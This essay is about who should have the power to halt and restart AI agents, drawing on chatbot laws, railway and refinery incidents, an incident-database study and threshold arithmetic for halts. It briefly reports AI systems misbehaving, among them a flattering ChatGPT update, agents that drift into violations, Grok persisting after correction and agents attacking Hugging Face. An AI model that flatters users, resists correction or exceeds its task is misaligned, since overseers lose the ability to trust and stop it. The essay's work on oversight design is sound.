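California's S.B. 243, in force since January 2026, is typical in relying on warnings. The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It also needs a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. New York similarly requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue and ask for an injunction, but a court is unlikely to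 act before the conversation ends.

Users can halt a chatbot by closing the app, but a lonely teenager may not want to, and a parent who would want to may not know that the conversation is happening. A reminder every three hours helps only if the user can act on it. Draft Chinese rules of December 2025 went a little further and would have required a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword. That would protect users from messages begging them to stay, but they would still have to ask to leave.

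The broadest halt so far came from a supplier, and no user could have imposed it. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves.

### What one user cannot see

A user who stops an agent stops only one running copy, while everyone else's copies continue with the same model and the same fault. Users are also badly placed to recognise harm that is small in each case but large in total. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their doubtful ideas. Users who received this praise had no obvious reason to stop the system, and OpenAI later explained that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release, following widespread complaints.

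Even within one task, a user who reviews each step separately may find every step reasonable and approve them all. Perez describes research on agents that gradually drift from their assignment until they commit a violation. In one of the studies he cites, a simple monitor that followed the whole sequence detected about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

An operator can make individual halts more useful by counting them. If ten users a day normally stop an agent and eighty stop it one morning, the operator should pause the agent for everyone and find out why. A sudden fall in the number also deserves attention, as Toyota's plant president recognised. The count could mislead if a group of users stopped the agent together in protest, but a short pause would give the operator time to discover that.

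People outside the company also need a way to report problems. The vendor's clerk who receives an order for 4,800 jars cannot halt the caterer's agent and doesn't know about the other 39 orders, but the clerk can refuse to ship the jars until someone other than the agent confirms the order. A telephone number on every order would be enough if a person with the authority to halt the agent answers it, including at night.

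## Different parties for stopping, confirming and restarting

The vendor's clerk has seen one absurd order, and the head of purchasing can look up the other 39. Only the agent's supplier might notice that other customers' agents are making the same mistake. The caterer could give each of them a power that fits what they know, rather than give one of them all the authority to stop the agent. Many people could start a narrow, brief halt. Fewer could widen or prolong it, and someone who doesn't profit from the agent would decide when it may run again.

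| Decision | Who may take it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Hold new orders | Any cook, or a vendor who telephones | Orders the agent has not yet sent |
| Release the hold, or stop the agent completely | The head of purchasing or a deputy | The agent, its helper and their keys |
| Suspend the model for other customers too | The supplier | Every agent with the same fault |
| Let a stopped agent buy again | The bookkeeper, after checking a day of trial orders | The corrected agent |

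More people can safely have the power to halt a system when a mistaken halt does little harm. A cook who wrongly holds a wedding order delays the shopping by a few minutes, but a supplier that wrongly suspends a model may interrupt work at thousands of businesses.

The head of purchasing shouldn't decide on the restart, because every day without the agent means more work and a worse budget for that department. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after the July outage without connecting the outage to the warning signs from May. A reviewer from outside the project might also have missed the connection, but would have had less reason to hurry.

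### The alarm in the carriage

Railways have divided the power to stop a train between crew and passengers for more than a century. Perez traces the passengers' share to a British law of 1868, which required railways to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew. By 1933, one rule book described an alarm marked "to stop train pull handle", with a £5 penalty for improper use. On current British trains, pulling the handle between stations usually alerts the driver but does not stop the train.

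A tunnel is a bad place to stop a train. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how the passenger alarm works on the Central line. Pulling the handle applies the emergency brake only if at least part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can reach it and passengers can get off without stepping near live rails. The driver can ask what is wrong over an intercom, while a controller in a distant room manages the trains behind.

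Each of them decides something the others can't judge. The passenger can smell smoke but may not know that the next platform is 40 seconds away, and the driver may not know that another train is close behind. Passing the alarm through the driver also limits the damage from pranks. Perez cites a British operator that counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delays.

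### Four minutes at Holland Park

On 25 August 2013, during the Notting Hill Carnival, staff at Notting Hill Gate station reported a burning smell from a westbound Central line train. The report reached the control room during a change of shift, and the controller who took the call had just arrived. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the controllers then had 73 seconds to radio the driver and hold the train at the next station, Holland Park, but nobody did. A colleague telephoned Holland Park to ask for someone to investigate, but the manager there later did not remember the call.

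The train had moved about five metres out of Holland Park when a passenger pulled an alarm and stopped it, leaving the front carriage partly in the tunnel. The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought he heard "fight". Passengers set off seven alarms in just under three minutes, but he thought the first alarm was sounding again. The intercom connected him to one carriage at a time and did not show him which one.

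Because part of the train was in the tunnel, the rules required him to investigate before opening the doors. He walked back through the train without his radio. By then the controllers were watching on the platform cameras as passengers climbed out, and they tried repeatedly to call him.

Most passengers heard no announcement, and no staff were on the platform for two and a half minutes. About 13 people, including children, got out by climbing over the barriers between carriages or forcing a door. A manager who had come down from the station control room on his own initiative opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the rest almost a minute later. The smoke had come from a faulty motor. RAIB concluded that passengers had been at virtually no risk from fire, though anyone who fell between the carriages could have been badly hurt.

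The first passenger alarm stopped the train within seconds, as intended, but nobody connected what the controllers knew about the smell with the driver's control of the doors. An AI operator that gives every employee a hold button could easily have the same problem. Whoever receives the alarms needs to see how many people have raised one and answer them quickly, because a cook who gets no response may unplug the server halfway through an order.

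RAIB recommended that London Underground review the design of the alarm equipment. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* reports that the company carried out a review and proposed no further action. In May 2023 smoke entered another train as it left a station, and an alarm stopped it with two carriages in the tunnel. The doors stayed shut, and about 100 of the roughly 500 passengers got themselves out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). RailAdvent's *Report released into uncontrolled evacuation of London Underground train* quotes the chief inspector of rail accidents as saying that the railway had used Holland Park to train staff for some years and then dropped it from the syllabus.

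### Recommending a refinery shutdown

California's 2017 refinery rule divides the power in a similar way. Under the text in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, any employee of the refinery or its contractors may recommend a shutdown, and the unit's operator may order one. The refinery must document every recommendation and every shutdown.

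The written record is useful because an operator who ignores a recommendation to shut down knows that investigators may read the record later. But the rule is weaker than it could be because it sets no deadline for answering such a recommendation, although it gives a refinery 30 days to answer a written hazard report in writing. It is stricter about leaks like the one at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Before letting employees near a leak, the refinery must isolate the equipment, shut the process down, or have defined conditions for handling the leak that are at least as safe.

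The rule also covers restarting. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, the refinery must carry out a safety review before hazardous materials go back into the unit. The reviewers confirm that repairs match the design, emergency procedures are in place and affected staff have finished their training. The company that profits from the restart still runs the review, but one of the reviewers must be an employee who currently works in the unit and will therefore be near the equipment.

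That employee's role is now in dispute. *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, reports that an oil industry association sued over the rule in 2019 and that the state agreed in a 2024 settlement to propose amendments. The amendments would let a refinery that had given notice of a safety activity proceed if an employee representative was missing, and would end unions' right to choose the representatives. A bill, SB 966, would put the 2017 provisions on employee participation and stopping work into statute. CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026) records that an Assembly member had the bill moved to the inactive file on 31 August.

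### Perez's proposal for AI

Perez wants to divide the power over AI agents similarly. Every company that controls a place where an agent can be halted would have to keep a working way to halt it there, and use it when ordered. For example, the model supplier would need a way to stop the model's output, and the cloud company would need a way to stop the server.

The agency that oversees the system could use the proposed emergency power over infrastructure only when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Suppose an agent is emptying bank accounts and its operator doesn't answer the phone. The agency could order the cloud company to stop the agent's program, and whoever runs the gateway to its payment tools to refuse its requests. The agency would have to give reasons, state the conditions for a restart and limit disruption to other users.

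The affected companies could get a prompt review. Perez does not say how soon an order would expire unless the agency renewed it. The limit should probably be days, because a company that runs its business on an agent could go bankrupt during the 60 days that a US clean-air order can last.

Perez would also give operators something like the refinery worker's right to recommend a shutdown. EU law requires the operator of a high-risk system to report a serious incident first to the supplier and then to the authorities. He would have the operator tell both at once. If the operator provided credible evidence that a halt might be justified, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

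Some of this has precedents, such as South Korea's power to act on imminent harm. But Perez found no AI law in force that supplies the following parts:

- a duty or power that covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips beneath them or the electricity supply
- a halt at several places at once, or an order in which to carry it out
- a duty on the companies behind one agent to help each other stop it
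- a rule on who may permit a restart, and on what evidence

The EU comes closest on cooperation, requiring the supplier of a high-risk system and its component providers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but only so that the supplier can comply with the law. EU law also specifies whom each company must notify when something goes wrong, but none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

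### The train above Lac-Mégantic

A system that has stopped can start again without anyone deciding that it should. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about 11 kilometres uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to stay pressurised.

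Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put it out, shut off the fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running, the air slowly leaked from the brakes. Shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The decision to stop the train had been ordinary, and the firefighters did what they were supposed to do, but they unknowingly removed one of the things holding the train in place. The Canadian government's response, as Perez describes it, therefore concerned parked trains. It ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of unattended cabs and to remove the reverser, the handle that sets a locomotive's direction. It also banned leaving trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track.

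The caterer's agent could start running again in much the same way. Suppose the engineer halts it only by stopping the server. Two days later the cloud company restarts the machine after routine maintenance, and the program starts with it, still confusing cases with jars. The caterer should therefore block the agent in at least two independent ways, such as stopping the server and cancelling a key. It should also delete the setting that restarts the program, which serves the same purpose as removing the reverser, and leave a note telling the next engineer whom to ask.

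A halted system also contains the evidence of what went wrong. After the Holland Park incident, London Underground did not set the train aside for investigators, and staff erased a computer log when they separated its carriages. The company began a formal investigation only after the story appeared in the press. An operator should therefore copy an agent's logs and memory before anyone repairs it.

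Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is off, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water running. This would also make it easier to decide calmly whether to restart the system, because nobody would have to turn a faulty agent back on just to restore essential services.

### Who says it may run again

A manager inspected the train at Holland Park and found no fire, but procedure required the London Fire Brigade to give the all-clear before the station could reopen. The brigade did not run the trains, so it lost nothing by taking its time. The firefighters let the train leave without passengers and with staff on board ready to stop it, and the station reopened about 45 minutes after the first alarm.

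An independent reviewer who gains nothing from the restart, and gets the blame if it goes wrong, may keep a harmless system off for months. The reviewer should therefore have to answer by a deadline and give reasons, and the operator should be able to appeal. Missing the deadline should not restart the system automatically, because the reviewer may just be away. The conditions for restarting should also describe the fault to be fixed, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX and, more informally, for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 returned in stages after the government had checked Anthropic's repair.

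A restart can be limited at first, just as a halt can. The caterer's agent could spend its first day drafting orders for a person to send, and then be allowed to buy only bread. The bookkeeper is about as independent a reviewer as a business that small can have, and that is independent enough for an agent that orders jars. An agent that runs a hospital's pharmacy needs a reviewer from outside the hospital.

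### Everyone waiting for someone else

The main objection to dividing the power is that each holder may wait for another to act, whereas a single officer knows that nobody else will. For example, the cook might assume that the head of purchasing has seen the orders, and the head of purchasing might assume that the supplier is dealing with the problem, while the cloud company waits for a formal request.

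Perez's example is the coalition against the Conficker worm, which ICANN convened. Infected computers checked a constantly changing list of internet addresses for instructions, so blocking the worm required help from registries in many countries. Members could only ask one another for help, because anyone they tried to force would have quit. The volunteers blocked most of the addresses, which is more than we would expect if the objection were right. They had much less success with the millions of computers already infected, whose owners and internet providers had no duty to clean them.

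Conficker is fairly weak evidence against Perez's proposal, because the coalition that fought it had neither legal authority nor a plan agreed beforehand, and he would require both. His plan would bind every company that would have to help with a halt, whereas the plans he found in existing laws and company policies each cover only one firm's own system. A caterer can't negotiate with a cloud company the size of Amazon, so in practice the duties would have to come from legislation or standard contracts.

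The Holland Park case is harder to answer. One company employed the driver, the controllers and the station staff. It had a rule book, a special plan for the Carnival and assessors who had tested the driver five times in the past year. But the driver's training covered alarms from only one carriage at a time. A plan for halting an agent needs rehearsals in which several things go wrong at once, and somebody has to keep holding them after people have forgotten the last accident.

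The plan should also settle what happens when somebody doesn't respond. Perez found a good rule in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. If a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail. The driver of the next train had to stop when one went off, and had to treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger. Guards, drivers and gatekeepers all carried the charges, so many people could start a halt, and confusion further up the line could not end it.

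Most agents could follow the same rule, under which a cook's hold stays in force until someone with the authority lifts it. An agent that controls a train in a tunnel or a refinery unit cannot, because stopping may be more dangerous than carrying on. The plan for such an agent has to name a second person and the number of minutes after which the decision passes to them.

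## Whether legal authority or technical means is what is missing

Passing the decision to a second person helps if the first is away or unwilling, but not if the agent has no working off switch. Who should hold the authority therefore depends partly on whether harmful AI systems keep running because nobody has the legal authority to stop them or because nobody has the technical means. Perez tried to answer this question by counting.

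### Counting 1,400 incidents

He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near harm involving AI, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. His copy dates from May 2026 and contains 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, and neither saw the other's answers.

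The models first decided whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what stopped the system, if anything did. Finally, they judged whether a stop had been available and, if not, whether what was missing was a technology that somebody would have had to build or the legal authority to use existing means.

When the models disagreed on a case Perez had reviewed, he used his own ruling. He settled many of the other disagreements with six fixed rules and gave the rest whichever answer was worse for his argument. He registered this procedure publicly before applying it to the whole set, although he had already looked at the disagreements in 200 incidents.

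Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Microsoft made one of the private decisions in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of the bot's first racist posts. The technical cutoff, what most people mean by a kill switch, was the least common kind of stop.

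In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. The models classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. A security robot that ran into a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because the hazard detection that would have stopped it did not yet exist.

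A company can nearly always switch off its own system, so "missing authority" here usually means that Perez found nobody entitled to make it do so. The 506 cases therefore support giving that power to somebody outside the company.

### The opposite result for agents

Authority was missing more often than technology in cases of economic harm (128 to 11), harm to society (129 to 14) and harm from information (236 to 50). In cases of physical harm, technology was missing more often, in 51 cases compared with 13 for authority. Technology was also missing more often in cases involving agents, which in this study include self-driving cars and patrolling robots.

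| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez emphasises the last two columns, which show that for agents, technology is missing six times as often as authority. The column for unused stops, which follows from his other figures by subtraction, may matter more, because in 47 of the 82 incidents in which an agent kept running, somebody could have stopped it and did not. OpenAI's on-call staff made the same mistake when they let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert.

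There are too few cases involving agents to base a law on. The 30 cases of missing technology involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Of the 35 cases in which either authority or technology was missing, 24 involved physical harm. In the other 11, agents did other kinds of harm, such as ordering too many jars. Authority was missing in three of those cases and technology in eight.

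Agents were also stopped more often than other systems, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of agents or because agents are more dangerous.

### How far to trust the count

The database contains only publicly reported incidents. It will rarely include cases where an engineer quietly switches off a faulty agent before it does much harm, so the 80% probably overstates how often nothing stops a harmful system. In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by the communications company Sinch, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deploying it (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). That figure counts companies that did so at least once, so it is not directly comparable to Perez's 20%, but it suggests that many halts never become public.

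Many incidents also don't become public. In a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, nearly two-thirds reported security incidents related to AI agents in the past year. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* notes that Token Security, which sells protection against such incidents, commissioned the survey. Even allowing for possible bias, one year's incidents at these few hundred organisations would be more than double the 120 agent incidents in the whole database.

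The two models agreed on the most important question, whether a stop had been available, in only 60% of incidents. They agreed in 91% on whether AI was central and in 80% on what stopped the system. Two coders guessing at random, using each answer as often as the models did, would have agreed on whether a stop had been available about 41% of the time. The models' Cohen's kappa on that question is therefore 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

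Perez has no such score for the split between authority and technology, because he recorded that split only after settling the disagreements. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and reclassified five. The finding that most systems were not stopped is more reliable, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had no stop.

The most serious problem is the classification of deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. Under one rule, the models had to classify these cases as missing authority because they mainly lacked a legal duty to take the content down. When Perez reversed the 78 cases in which he had used the rule to settle a disagreement, as a test, the share with missing authority fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%.

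But the models had already applied the rule themselves in many more cases. Of the 506 cases of missing authority, Claude cited the rule in 331, Codex in 322, and at least one of them in 404. Excluding those 404 leaves 102 cases of missing authority and 126 of missing technology, so authority would no longer be the more common gap. This is a harsh test, since the models might have classified many of the 404 the same way without the rule. Still, the headline result is largely about fake images and videos, and taking down a video has little in common with halting a running agent.

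The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. The mall's withdrawal of its robots within days of the collision didn't count as a stop because the harm was already complete. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 did count, even though one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

Perez did not include the comparison by harm and autonomy among the hypotheses he registered in advance, and the models were less reliable at judging autonomy than at judging what stopped a system. He settled the disputed agent cases himself. His copy of the database predates the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It contains only two cases of a system resisting a halt: a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and xAI's chatbot Grok, which kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

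### What each answer implies

If authority is missing, the remedy is to let a court or government agency order a halt. The operator or supplier already has the means to halt the system, so it could carry out the order as soon as it arrived. This remedy suits a program like COMPAS, which does its damage over years and whose users see no reason to stop using it.

If the means are missing, an official's order achieves nothing until somebody builds the control. The law should then start with Perez's proposed duty for companies to maintain working ways to stop an agent. He would also require a clearly marked manual stop on equipment that an agent controls, which anyone present could use without a password. For a robot or a vehicle, this effectively gives the authority to halt it to whoever is nearby, since an agency could not respond in time.

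An operator that has both the authority and the means to stop a system, but hesitates to do so, needs a rule that pauses the system by default, a circuit breaker, or an officer who loses nothing when the system is down. A government agency could overrule a reluctant operator, but only if it learned of the problem while the system was still running. For AI agents, the incident record therefore supports improving operators' controls and reducing their hesitation more than it supports creating a new government power. That support is weak, and it comes from past accidents, few of which involved software agents as capable as today's.

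### What companies know about their own off switches

ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related jobs. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Among European respondents, 59% did not know.

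ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether such a process existed. ISACA ran the poll itself and sells courses and credentials in managing AI risks.

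An auditor may not know what the engineers can do, so these answers don't show that the organisations lack an off switch. But a security analyst who sees an agent misbehaving at night and doesn't know whom to call is in much the same position as one with no switch. ISACA also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%, while 20% did not know. The person responsible for harm may not have the authority to halt the system, so even respondents who named someone may not have named the right person to call.

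Another widely reported survey is much less informative than its headlines suggest. In April 2026 Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and advice to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. According to its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 38% chose reporting failures to regulators, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and the rest chose one of two other areas. Because respondents had to choose one area, the 34% could include people whose banks had excellent kill switches but were even better prepared in the other areas.

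The survey did not measure how many banks have a kill switch, but Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% in its press release as saying that the protocols "aren't in place". American Banker then ran the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

Duffus and May (2026), two of the company's employees, make a more useful argument in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* They point out that banks usually buy their AI, so the power to take it offline often belongs to the vendor. A bank can name an officer to stop the system, but that officer has no authority to do so unless the contract grants it. They add that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't use it because essential work would stop too. A bank with both problems could lack the authority, the means and the willingness to stop its AI.

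One survey points more directly to missing technical means. *Enterprises Are Running AI Agents in Production. Most Can't Control Them* (Ellison, 2026) reports that Kiteworks, which sells data security software, found that 60% of organisations can't terminate a misbehaving agent. It is unclear from the figure whether they lack a tool, a password or permission. Nearly every company behind these surveys sells something a worried reader might buy, so the percentages are better treated as evidence of confusion than as measurements of how many agents nobody can stop.

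### Rehearsals

A drill is better evidence than a questionnaire because somebody has to perform the halt. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies whether they had tested a worldwide rollback of a model within the past year, whether they had held a live emergency drill, and whether they had a response plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty at all hours.

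Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed all of these. OpenAI described its response plans and cited its 2025 rollback of a flattering version of ChatGPT, but did not mention a live drill. Anthropic referred the Future of Life Institute to its published documents, and the results show no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta. The companies reported on themselves, and Z.ai's overall grade was only D−, so its perfect answer should not count for much. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, which suggests that a company able to switch off its own models may still not have settled who decides to do so.

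Governments have also rehearsed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, a research organisation, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks.

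In the first round, the officials had authority but lacked the evidence to use it. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. In the second round, the organisers introduced an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer, which left them without the means to use their authority.

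### Records that would settle it

Useful incident records would show when somebody first noticed the problem, when somebody ordered a halt, and when the agent's last action took effect. A long delay before the order suggests missing authority or hesitation, and recording whether the person who noticed was entitled to stop the system could help distinguish the two. If the long delay came after the order, that suggests the technical means were missing. The records should also cover near misses, successful halts, and the number of agents in use, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone.

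Regulators will soon hold some of this information under the reporting laws of California, New York and the EU, but Perez found that none of these laws provides for a public register. Regulators could publish the three times without naming the company. They could also require unannounced drills, which would produce the same figures without an accident. The caterer could run one on a quiet evening by asking a cook to report a fault, then counting the test orders that still go out after the head of purchasing says stop.

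## Missed halts, false halts and single points of failure

A drill might show that the caterer's head of purchasing usually spots a fault but sometimes misses one when reading the order log. The caterer could also give the owner and the engineer the authority to halt the agent. Whether that helps depends on how many of the three must agree to a halt. Requiring fewer people makes it easier to stop a faulty agent, but also easier to stop a sound one by mistake.

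### Three people, four rules

Suppose n people each decide, without consulting the others, whether to halt the agent. Each wants a halt with probability p, and the agent stops if at least k of them do. The probability that it stops is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where the sum runs from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly j people want a halt.

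In an invented example, three people each want a halt 80% of the time when the agent is faulty and 5% of the time when it is sound. If two must agree, the chance of stopping a faulty agent is the chance that exactly two want a halt (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384) plus the chance that all three do (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), which is 0.896. The same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.8 and 0.95 in place of 0.2 gives the chance of stopping a sound agent. The last two columns below assume that the three people consider 10,000 alerts, and that 1 in 100 comes from a faulty agent.

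| Who must want the halt | Faulty agent stops | Sound agent stops | Missed halts | False halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 0.8 | 1,412 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 10.4 | 72 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 48.8 | 1.2 |
| A lone holder | 80% | 5% | 20 | 495 |

Requiring two of three holders to agree leads to fewer missed halts and fewer false halts than relying on a lone holder, which is the best argument for a threshold rule. Requiring all three misses almost half the faults, because one person who fails to notice is enough to block the halt. Choosing between letting any one holder halt the system and requiring two is harder, and depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

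### How much worse a missed halt must be

Letting any one of three people halt the agent, rather than requiring two to agree, prevents 9.6 missed halts and adds about 1,340 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed halt does more than about 140 times as much harm as a false one.

The figure is so high because the two rules differ only when exactly one person wants a halt, and the fault is real in only about 1 of every 140 such cases. When exactly two people want a halt, the fault is real about 35% of the time, so requiring two of three is better than requiring all three if a missed halt is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false one.

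Whether any one person should be able to halt an agent, or two of three should have to agree, depends heavily on how many alerts are real. If 1 alert in 10 came from a faulty agent, letting any one person halt it would be better once a missed halt did 13 times as much harm as a false one. If only 1 in 1,000 did, a missed halt would have to do about 1,400 times as much harm. An operator that wants a single person to be able to stop its agent should therefore start by improving the monitor to reduce false alerts.

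The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the theory for companies choosing projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they compared a hierarchy, in which every level must approve a project, with a "polyarchy", in which any one person can approve it. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees, in which a project needs k approvals out of n. If the project is halting the agent, a rule that lets any one of three parties halt it is a polyarchy, and a rule that requires all three to agree is a hierarchy.

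They proved that a majority is the best requirement when people are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and projects break even on average. When bad projects are common or expensive, more people should have to approve. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of people added. According to a later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, the two extreme rules are usually inefficient. The caterer's example fits this, since two of three is the cheapest of the four rules whenever a missed halt costs between 1.8 and 140 times as much as a false one.

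### Different rules for different halts

Suppose a missed halt costs the caterer $6,000 in unwanted jars. A cook who wrongly holds new orders for a few minutes might waste $20 of somebody's time. The missed halt is 300 times as expensive, so any one person should be able to impose the hold. Wrongly switching the agent off for the whole day before a wedding might cost $1,000. The missed halt is then only six times as expensive, so two of the three people should have to agree.

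A supplier considering withdrawing a model from all its customers has to make the same comparison on a larger scale. If the fault affects only a few customers, a needless withdrawal may do more harm than the fault, and the supplier should require unanimous agreement or, better, find a narrower halt. If the fault affects every customer, missing it also does more harm, and fewer people should have to agree. The number required depends on the ratio of the two harms, so a broad halt does not always need a large majority.

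Restarting is different because the agent has already given someone a reason to stop it. Suppose that half the agents waiting to restart are still faulty, and that the same three people review them with the same error rates. If two approvals are enough, a faulty agent gets through 10.4% of the time. If all three must approve, it gets through 0.8% of the time, but the reviewers also turn down 14.3% of the properly repaired agents. Requiring all three is still better if running a faulty agent does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as keeping a sound one off, a much easier threshold to meet than 140. The reviewers can also look at a rejected agent again the next day.

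### When everyone means well

Letting anyone halt the agent leads to false halts even if nobody is careless or malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the action is harmful and each member independently has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

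In an example from Bostrom and his colleagues, one person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but if four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about 50%. When everyone must agree, the most doubtful member can instead block a good action. They cite the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that people share their evidence before acting or, if they can't, require a larger expected benefit when more people are able to act. This makes sense for a halt that would interrupt thousands of businesses, but it is poor advice for a cook wondering whether to hold an order. A cook who assumes that somebody else would have stopped the agent if it were really faulty is thinking much like the students who heard the seizure over the intercom.

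Bostrom and colleagues also note that the problem is milder when people can undo the action, so the caterer should make holds brief and easy to reverse rather than teach the cooks to hesitate. They warn of a costly tug-of-war between people who disagree, which could happen if one person could stop the agent and another could immediately restart it. Requiring more agreement for a restart prevents this.

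### Sensors that vote

Safety engineers apply the same arithmetic to equipment. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the protection fails only if both valves fail. But either can also close by mistake, so needless shutdowns are twice as common as with one valve. Engineers call this arrangement "one out of two".

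A plant with three sensors can shut down when any one of them signals danger, or only when two do. If each sensor gives false alarms at a rate λ, the first arrangement causes needless shutdowns at a rate of 3λ. Under the second, a needless shutdown happens only if another sensor gives a false alarm before somebody repairs the first, so the rate is about 6λ²T, where T is the average repair time. If each sensor gives one false alarm in ten years and takes three days to repair, needless shutdowns happen about once every three years when one signal is enough and about once in 2,000 years when two are required.

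Engineers care about needless shutdowns for safety reasons as well as for the lost production. Ye warns that operators may stop trusting a shutdown system that trips too often and bypass it, and that each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Frequent false halts can therefore lead to missed ones. Staff faced with 1,412 false halts of a purchasing agent would probably have disconnected the button, so the any-one rule may do worse in practice than in the table.

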